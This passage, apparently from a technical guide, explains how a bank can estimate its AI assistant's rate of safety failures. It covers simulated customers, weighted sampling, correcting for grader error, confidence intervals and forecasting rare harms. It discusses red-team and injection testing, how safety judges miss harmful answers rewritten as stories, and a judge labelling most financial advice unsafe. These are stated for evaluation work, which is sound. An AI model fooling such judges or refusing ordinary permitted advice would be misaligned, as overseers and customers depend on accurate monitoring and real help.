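Test results also depend on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only that model, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The paper also compared simulated customers with real people from several countries. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage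 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so they were less accurate for the group the agent served worse.

A user simulator can match people on average and still be unrealistic. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers matched people in task completion and number of turns but chose different products and approached the conversation differently.

These experiments measured whether the agent finished its task, not whether it did harm. A patient, well-spoken simulator will probably also make an assistant look safer, because it never gets angry or says something alarming while asking about fees. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

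The bank can then run a pilot with a random 2% of customers. Inviting customers at random is better than asking for volunteers, who may differ from other customers. After a few weeks, the pilot conversations should replace the invented ones, and the bank can check how far off its first estimate was.

### Weighting routine, sensitive and hostile traffic

With a random sample, testers spend most of their time on routine questions, such as those about opening hours. The bank can instead sort its traffic into groups (strata), test each one separately and weight each result by the group's share of real conversations. If group h makes up a share w_h of traffic and the assistant fails on it at rate p_h, the overall failure rate is the sum of w_h × p_h over all groups.

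Suppose 98% of the bank's conversations are routine, 1.9% are sensitive (about debt or bereavement, for instance) and 0.1% are hostile:

| Traffic | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 0.01% | 0.0098% | 20 |
| Sensitive | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.0095% | 19 |
| Hostile | 0.1% | 8% | 0.0080% | 16 |
| All | 100% | | 0.0273% | 55 |

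Testing only the hostile group would give a failure rate of 8%. Applying that rate to all conversations would predict 16,000 failures a month instead of about 55. The table also shows that stopping every hostile user would still leave 39 failures a month, most of them affecting customers who did nothing unusual.

The calculation works only if the cases in each group are a random sample of the real conversations in that group. Red-team attacks aren't, because most real hostile users are less skilled. The total also depends on each group's share of conversations. If 0.3% of conversations were hostile instead of 0.1%, it would rise to about 87 failures a month.

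The bank should draw most of its test sample from the routine group, which has by far the largest weight, even though the hostile group is more interesting. If it instead tested 2,000 conversations from each of the three groups, it would most likely see no routine failures. A single one would put the routine failure rate at 0.05% and add 98 failures a month to the estimate.

Social media companies have used this kind of weighting for years. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that show content that breaks its rules. For some violations, the company samples more heavily from places where they are more likely to appear, such as groups rather than the main feed.

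*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples content to estimate how much of it violates policy. Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score from the company's safety models, and the estimate weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance. The score affects only which items are checked, not how they are labeled, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't bias it. Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

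The bank could similarly use its input filter to choose which conversations to check, taking one in ten of those it flags and one in a hundred of the rest. Suppose the sample of 400 flagged conversations contains three failures and the sample of 1,960 others contains one. Each failure in the flagged sample represents 10 failures and the one in the other sample represents 100, which gives 130 failures in 200,000 conversations, or 0.065%. The unweighted rate, 4 out of 2,360, would be 0.17%.

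Relying too heavily on the risk score can make estimates less precise than ignoring it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score made the margin of error 46% narrower than ignoring it did. Very heavy use made the margin 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then had very large weights in the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so customer complaints are an unreliable source, even if they may be cheaper. A customer who receives a wrong but pleasant answer has no reason to complain.

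### Rare failures and determined attackers

A representative sample contains rare failures only as often as real traffic does. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among a million simulated ones. Meta has the same problem and publishes only an upper bound for its rarest violations.

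The bank's samples would be much smaller. Suppose one of the 800,000 answers its assistant gives in a month encourages a customer to end their life. A random sample of 20,000 of that month's messages has a 2.5% chance of including the one that led to that answer. Sampling sensitive conversations more heavily improves the odds only if somebody has already identified the right group of conversations. For the most severe harms, the bank still has to write the test cases itself.

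Like any fixed attack set, replayed traffic can't show how attackers would adapt to the new version. It also contains no attempts to abuse features that didn't exist when it was recorded. For example, if the bank lets its assistant make payments next month, last month's conversations can't show how criminals will respond.

Attackers can also change the weights. The estimate of 55 failures assumes that 0.1% of conversations are hostile. If one criminal's text reaches 10,000 conversations in a month, that share rises to about 5%. At the same 8% failure rate, about 800 attacks would succeed instead of 16.

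## Grading the answers and correcting for grader error

A person grading 20,000 answers from the bank's assistant at two minutes each would need about 670 hours. Most operators therefore leave much of the grading to software, which makes mistakes. When real failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them, and the reported failure rate is then mostly the result of grader error.

### Four kinds of grader

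| Grader | What it can decide | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Whether a reply contains a planted name, or whether a handover reached the staff queue | Almost nothing | It misses paraphrases and unusual spellings. |
| Trained classifier | Whether a reply belongs to a category it has learned, such as hate speech | Little per answer, but somebody has to label the training examples | It may do badly on policies or kinds of text that were not in its training. |
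| Language-model judge | Whether a reply breaks a written rule, including one of the bank's own | More per answer | Its verdict can change between runs, and it may favour long replies. |
| Human reviewer | Almost anything, including cases the policy did not foresee | By far the most | People get tired, and they disagree about borderline cases. |

The entries on software mostly follow IMDA, which advises having experts check a sample of the automated verdicts. The middle two kinds overlap, because many classifiers are language models with extra training. A sensible default is the cheapest grader that can decide the question. A rule may be enough to detect planted account data, but not to judge a reply to a customer in distress.

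### Validating a grader

Before relying on a grader, the bank should run it on answers that people have already labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes.

If 0.2% of answers are failures, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two, far too few to measure the grader's sensitivity. The bank has to collect failures deliberately, from adversarial tests, past incidents and test copies with the safeguards switched off. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends including answers from several models, because a grader may make different mistakes on each, and using separate labelled data to tune the grader. The good answers should come from the same kind of test as the ones to be graded, since a grader that passes 99% of routine replies may pass far fewer of the borderline ones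 in an adversarial set.

Reviewers should not see the grader's verdict or know which version of the assistant wrote the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, required outside reviewers to first pass a quiz of ten labelled examples. The researchers then checked 90 of the reviewers' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

At least two people should label each answer independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose that two reviewers each find 20 failures among 1,000 answers, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 970 answers, or 97%, mainly because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which is 96.1% here:

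κ = (0.970 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.23

With agreement that poor, the bank should rewrite its failure rule before it validates any grader.

Sensitivity and specificity should be calculated separately for each category. A grader might catch 57 of 60 fraud failures (95%) but only 33 of 60 self-harm failures (55%), and the pooled sensitivity of 75% would be inaccurate for both.

### How 0.2% becomes 1.18%

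Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the bank runs it on 20,000 answers with a true failure rate of 0.2%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Good answers | 200 | 19,760 | 19,960 |
| Total | 236 | 19,764 | 20,000 |

The grader's flags give a failure rate of 236 / 20,000 = 1.18%, nearly six times the true rate. Only 36 of the 236 flags, or 15%, are correct, even though both of the grader's error rates seem acceptable. There are 499 good answers for every failure, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

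On an adversarial set where 20% of answers are failures, the same grader would report 18.8%, slightly too low, and 96% of the answers it flagged would be real failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the true failure rate above which a grader's reported rate becomes too low instead of too high. For this grader, it is 9.1%. Good results on an adversarial set are therefore weak evidence that a grader will be accurate on ordinary traffic.

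### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the bank knows the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), it can work back from the reported rate p to the true rate θ. The flags consist of the failures that the grader catches and the good answers that it wrongly flags:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

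For the bank, the corrected rate is (0.0118 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0018 / 0.89, or 0.2%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Medical screening has the same difficulty, because healthy people usually far outnumber sick ones.

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Such a grader flags good and bad answers at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information and the denominator is zero. When the sum is just above 1, the denominator is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

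The corrected rate can also be negative. If the grader flags 0.9% of the answers but flagged 1% of good answers in validation, the corrected rate is −0.11%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this happens often. It happens either by chance or because the grader's error rates on the new answers differ from those in the validation sample. The bank should report zero with an upper limit and check which explanation is more likely.

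### Uncertainty in the validation sample

Suppose the 99% specificity was estimated from 1,000 good answers, 10 of which the grader wrongly flagged. Another sample of 1,000 could easily have produced 5 or 12 false alarms. With 5, the corrected failure rate would be 0.76%, and with 12 it would be slightly below zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less here. If sensitivity were 85% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 0.20% to 0.21%.

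Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected rate:

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of answers graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good answers and failures in the validation sample. The first term is ordinary sampling error in the graded answers, and the other two are sampling error in the validation sample. With 20,000 graded answers, 1,000 validated good answers and 100 validated failures, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.9%. Leaving out the validation terms would give 0.03% to 0.37%, which is much too narrow. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several interval methods in use treat sensitivity and specificity as known.

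The wide interval makes it hard to prove that an assistant is safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether the true failure rate is below a limit. The test converts the limit into the rate the grader would report, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the bank's grader would report 1.45%. Subtracting the margin lowers the pass mark to 0.91%, and the assistant passes only if its reported rate is below that. But false alarms alone should produce a rate of about 1%, so even an assistant that never failed would probably not pass. With 10,000 validated good answers, the pass mark would rise to 1.23%.

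The choice of grader also depends on how rare failures are. Collot and colleagues compare a judge that caught 76% of violations and passed 85% of good answers with one that caught 57% and passed 92%. The second was right more often overall (90% against 85%) because most of the answers were good. They prefer the first because its sensitivity and specificity average higher. That choice makes sense for comparing models that fail fairly often. But at a failure rate of 0.2%, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a slightly narrower interval for the second judge, which raises about half as many false alarms.

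### Human review of the flagged answers

With failures this rare, the bank might do better to drop the grader and have people label 1,100 random answers. They would find about two failures, which gives an interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.66% for the failure rate. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels only if the judge is accurate enough for the task. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better.

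It is better to use the grader to select answers for people to read. If reviewers check all 236 flagged answers and reject the 200 false alarms, 36 failures remain, or 0.18% of all answers. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives 0.2% again.

| Method | Answers that people label | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 0 | 1.18% | 1.0–1.3% |
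| Grader with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 1,100 | 0.20% | 0–0.9% |
| People alone | 1,100 | 0.18% | 0.02–0.66% |
| Grader, with human review of every flag | 336 | 0.20% | 0.1–0.3% |

The 336 labels cover the 236 flagged answers plus 100 known failures used to measure sensitivity. Reviewers should get some passed answers mixed in with the flagged ones, because people who know that every answer was flagged may confirm too many of the flags.

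Reviewing the flagged answers doesn't find the four failures that the grader passed. If the grader's sensitivity were 45%, reviewers would confirm 18 failures instead of 36, and they couldn't tell from the flagged answers that more than half were missing. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same problem in medicine, where usually only people with a positive result get a confirmatory test. Spot checks of the passed answers would hardly help the bank, since only about one in 4,900 is a missed failure. The estimate therefore depends on the known failures being about as hard to detect as those in real use.

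### How reliable safety judges are

A grader can be very accurate on one kind of text and much worse on another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the answers as stories. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels reached the same verdicts, but three of the judges missed more of the harmful answers:

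| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Harmless answers flagged, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The sample is small and the judges are now old. False-alarm rates of 10% to 22% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the rates would probably be lower there because these answers came from datasets for testing attacks. Still, the large change for HarmBench is a good reason to revalidate the judge whenever the assistant's style changes, even if its policy stays the same.

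In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose models judge whether answers were safe. On requests about subjects such as violence and crime, the models agreed 92% of the time, with a chance-corrected score of 0.60. On requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but the chance-corrected score was −0.04, no better than guessing.

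Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, and a bank might well agree. The judges may have been applying different policies. If so, giving them the bank's failure rule and some borderline examples should help, as the handling contracts did in COPAL.

The wording of an answer also affected its grade. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had each advice answer rewritten in ten ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on the versions matched only 78% of the time. Some versions made the recommendation sound more or less confident, which could reasonably change a verdict. One inconsistency is harder to justify: Gemini labelled an answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation, citing missing warnings, though both versions lacked them. In a manual check, Gemini was better at judging what an answer contained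 than at spotting what was missing. The bank can expect the same weakness when a grader assesses a repayment plan that ignores a customer's despair.

Judges have particular trouble grading answers produced by attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four specialised judges were right only slightly more often than chance on a balanced set of 2,746 answers. This result exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would mark as safe. Using a panel of judges did not reliably fix the errors, because on some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

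The audit also found that false alarms inflate success rates for attacks that make many attempts. If the bank's grader has a specificity of 99% and its errors are independent, it would report at least one success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts each, even if no attack ever worked. A person should confirm at least one success in each scenario that the bank counts as broken, unless a check of the system's state has already done so.

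### Error rates that belong to one version

Validating a grader once and applying the same correction to every later version of the assistant can give badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

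A small change in the grader's specificity can mislead the bank. Suppose a new version of the assistant also has a true failure rate of 0.2%, but it adds more caveats, and the grader's specificity falls from 99% to 98.5%. The reported rate rises to 1.68%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.76%, so the new version's failure rate looks nearly four times as high as the old one's. The bank should label a fresh sample of answers from each major version, or have people review the flagged answers from both versions.

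Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a rate is raw or corrected, which answers the validation used, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. They should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals. The bank might write: "We estimate that 0.20% of answers were failures (95% interval 0.1–0.3%). The grader flagged 236 of 20,000, and reviewers confirmed 36. It caught 90 of 100 known failures by this version." If the grader is poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

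### Changing the grader

If the bank replaced its grader in July with one that has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.7%, the new grader would flag 94 of the same 20,000 answers. The reported rate would fall from 1.18% to 0.47%, which would look like a large improvement even though the assistant had not changed.

To make scores comparable across a change of grader, the bank can run the new grader on stored answers from earlier months and redraw the whole series. If there are too many answers to regrade, a random sample from each month is enough. The bank should use the answers customers received at the time, because putting the old questions to today's assistant would mix the effects of changing the grader with those of changing the assistant. Running both graders for a month or two also lets staff read the answers on which the graders disagree.

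The bank can't convert the old rates by multiplying them by a fixed factor, because the ratio between the two graders' rates changes with the true failure rate. The new grader's rate is 40% of the old one's when the true failure rate is 0.2%, but 72% of it when the true rate is 2%. If the old answers no longer exist, the bank can instead compare rates corrected for grader error, although these have wider intervals.

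The bank has to measure the new grader's own sensitivity and specificity. As Fiedler notes, it can do this without new human labels by running the grader on the existing validation sample, provided the sample still represents the assistant's answers. If the content policy has also changed, people have to relabel the sample first.

A grader can also change without the bank deciding to replace it, for example when a supplier updates its model or a colleague tidies its instructions. The bank should keep the same model version where it can, and rerun the grader every month on the same few hundred labelled answers. If its verdicts on those answers shift, the grader has changed, and that month's failure rate is not comparable with the previous month's.

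## How many test cases a claimed rate needs

Suppose the bank grades 1,000 randomly chosen conversations without error and finds two failures. The observed rate is 0.2%, but another 1,000 conversations could easily have contained none or five. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. At the usual 95% level, a sound method gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

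### Intervals for rates near zero

The usual textbook formula takes the observed rate p from n trials and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

It assumes that the error follows a symmetrical bell curve (the normal distribution), which is accurate enough when a test has plenty of both failures and passes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for AI benchmarks, which often have thousands of questions and many wrong answers. Near zero it breaks down:

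| Method | 2 failures in 1,000 | 0 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.02% to 0.72% | 0% to 0.37% |

A negative failure rate is impossible, and the range from 0% to 0% would mean that 1,000 good conversations had proved the assistant perfect.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its limits are

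[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval follows the same idea but uses the binomial distribution directly, and it tends to be slightly too wide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that normal-formula intervals are unreliable on small test sets and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson and a Bayesian method called Jeffreys scored best on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value. For the bank, the choice between Wilson and exact hardly matters.

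### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, only the upper limit is of interest. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

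p ≈ 3 / n

No failures in 1,000 trials therefore put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. (The table above gives 0.37% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails | Monthly failures at this rate, in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | 2,000 |
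| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 20 |

Estimating a rate takes more trials than ruling one out. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about half its value, the bank would need around 15 failures, which means about 15,000 trials.

The limit applies only to cases like the ones in the test. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

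Kaur applied this calculation to public sets of harmful prompts. A system that produces harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a widely used set. The largest set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a system that produced no harmful answers on it could still have a rate as high as 0.14%.

### The Starter Kit's sample sizes

If a test finds no failures, the sizes that IMDA suggests for a narrow topic give 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rate of 9.5% (30 prompts) and 5.8% (50 prompts). For a wider topic, the limits are 3.0% (100 prompts) and 1.5% (200 prompts).

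Sets of this size are enough to find common faults. If an assistant mishandles one in ten prompts on a topic, 50 prompts will almost certainly produce at least one failure. But a bank that ran 50 prompts about self-harm without a failure would still know little about how rare such failures are, and reporting a 0% failure rate would be misleading. IMDA says no size is right for every test and advises adding more edge cases where the risk is higher.

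A footnote in the Starter Kit says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. This is harder to defend. If "detecting" means seeing at least one failure, the chance of doing so in 10,000 independent trials is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance takes about 92,000.

The footnote cites the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. The article gives no derivation and no extra assumption that would make the figure correct, so it appears to be an error. It may come from the fact that a failure rate of 0.01% produces one failure on average in 10,000 trials. With 10,000 prompts, 99.99% confidence is possible only for failure rates of about 0.09% or more.

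Mohiuddin used the figure to argue that testing by volume is impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument. The same article gives "1 critical per 5K runs" as an example of how to report a simulation test. One failure in 5,000 runs is a rate of 0.02%, but the exact confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the true rate could be more than five times as high. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, which can at best rule out rates above about 1%.

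### Repeated runs and related cases

The rule of three requires independent trials, and many safety tests don't have them. For example, the 720 unsuccessful attacks in the commissioned test of Auto Mode were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. The upper limit would be 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but it is 4.1% if only the scenarios are.

The higher figure is an upper limit on the share of similar scenarios that would break at least once in ten runs. It is also a cautious limit on the failure rate per run, because a vulnerable scenario might break every time. If vulnerable scenarios broke half the time, the limit per run would be about 2%. The 0.4% figure is right only if all scenarios are equally hard to break, which is rarely true of injection attacks.

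*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) rightly bases its safety claim on the number of independent test cases. The automated evaluator it tested raised no false alarms on 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting 54 combinations of component and test condition would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only.

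The bank's 480 adversarial cases come from 60 seeds. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6% if all the cases are independent and 4.9% if only the seeds are independent.

When some cases do fail, a clustered standard error allows for the relationship between them. The calculation first adds up the results within each seed and then measures how much the seed totals vary. Suppose 11 of the 480 cases fail, a rate of 2.3%:

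| | Failures in 11 different seeds | Failures in two seeds (8 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Clustered standard error | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

In the second column, the 480 cases contain about as much information as 73 independent ones. A rough Wilson interval with n = 73 runs from 0.6% to 8.8%, compared with 1.3% to 4.1% for n = 480. With no failures at all, both standard errors are zero, so the bank has to go back to counting seeds.

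The difference can be just as large on real benchmarks. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. The clustered one was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation, including for repeated runs of one item.

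### More runs or more cases

Repeating each case helps less than adding new ones. Miller splits the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of runs per case, V measures how much the cases differ from one another, and W measures how much a typical case's result varies between runs. Adding cases reduces the whole variance, but adding runs reduces only the W/K part. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run of each case cuts the variance by a third, and further runs can bring the total cut to at most two-thirds. Doubling the number of cases instead halves the variance.

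Repeated runs are still the only way to learn how reliable the assistant is on a particular case. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran prompts 20 times each on Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single run matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts. Three runs raised this to 95%. However, the majority verdict is a poor standard for rare harm, because it counts a prompt that fails in 2 of 20 runs as safe.

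*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure-rate estimates for a single prompt change little after about 20 to 50 runs. A stable estimate of zero can still be wrong, because after 50 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on that prompt's failure rate is 5.8%.

The bank should test the model at the temperature its customers will get. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between cases. IMDA suggests a lower temperature when results vary a lot, but as a change to the application itself.

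### Comparing two versions

Suppose the bank runs its old and new versions on the same 2,000 independent prompts, once each:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,956 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 24 |

The old version fails 30 prompts (1.5%) and the new one fails 38 (1.9%). Both versions get the same result on 1,980 prompts, so only the other 20 help show which is safer. Of these, 14 are new failures and 6 are repairs. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 20 would be as likely to be a new failure as a repair, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would be 0.12. This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

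That does not make the versions equally safe. The observed increase is 0.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.04 to +0.84 points. If the prompts represented ordinary traffic, the new version could be causing nearly 1,700 more failures a month. To claim that it is no worse, the bank would have to decide beforehand how large an increase is acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

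The test could also easily have missed a real difference. If 70% of changed results were new failures in the long run, a test with 20 changed results would reach significance only about 42% of the time. If the same pattern continued over 4,000 prompts, with 28 new failures and 12 repairs, p would be about 0.02.

Pairing the results makes the test much more sensitive. Treating the two versions as separate samples would give an interval from −0.4 to +1.2 points, nearly twice as wide, because the interval would also reflect differences in prompt difficulty. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible because they reduce variance without requiring more test cases. If the prompts include variants of the same seeds, the paired comparison also needs a clustered standard error.

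*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, found that models broke a mandatory safety rule in 6 of 72 cases with the method under test and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but its interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The paper sensibly does not claim that the method reduces or improves safety.

The opposite mistake is common when a test has many categories. If the bank compares 20 unrelated categories and nothing has changed, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one will have p below 0.05. The bank should correct for the number of comparisons, or run a new test on any category with p below 0.05.

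### Failures too rare to sample directly

Stratified sampling can greatly reduce the number of trials needed if the bank knows where a rare failure occurs. Suppose the assistant could encourage self-harm only in conversations with customers in distress, which make up 0.5% of traffic, or 1,000 a month. The bank tests 3,000 of these conversations, three months' worth, and finds no failures. The failure rate within that group is then below 0.1%, so the rate across all traffic is below 0.0005%, or one conversation a month. Showing the same with a random sample of all traffic would take about 600,000 conversations.

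The saving holds only if the other conversations are safe. If the bank drops that assumption and tests 3,000 of them, again without a failure, the limit for all traffic goes back up to about 0.1%, or 200 conversations a month. A customer in despair who writes only about an overdraft fee could easily be placed in the group assumed to be safe.

Sampling limits how rare a failure even a large developer can expect to detect. Before checking ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set the lowest rate they expected to detect at about 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations without a failure.

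Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. A prompt may have produced only safe answers so far and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test prompt.
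2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that.

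The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and the experiment did not include attackers who adapt. Fitting a line to only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

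Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use fewer samples to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and sample from that. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes an answer one time in ten and the original one time in 100,000, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

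Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts when it wrote its most likely answer to each. When it wrote 10,000 random samples per prompt, the grader judged at least one answer harmful for 74% of the prompts. Some of these may be grading errors, since a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per answer would be enough to flag 63% of the prompts at least once.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each prompt in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one prompt, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Estimates from 30% of the rewrites predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, both groups appear to have included rewrites of the same prompts, so this is evidence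 about new wordings more than new topics.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The experiments also covered only single questions to small models that answer without step-by-step reasoning and have no filters or tools around them. The bank can still test its few most dangerous cases by running each one many times. Running one suicidal message 3,000 times without a failure would put the failure rate for that message below 0.1%. Given how much the wording matters, the bank would probably learn more from running 3,000 different messages once each.

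## Thresholds in published standards and guidance

Once the bank has measured its four rates, it has to decide whether they are good enough. China, Singapore and the industry consortium behind AILuminate have all published pass marks or grades for AI safety tests. The EU requires some providers to set their own.

### China's GB/T 45654-2025

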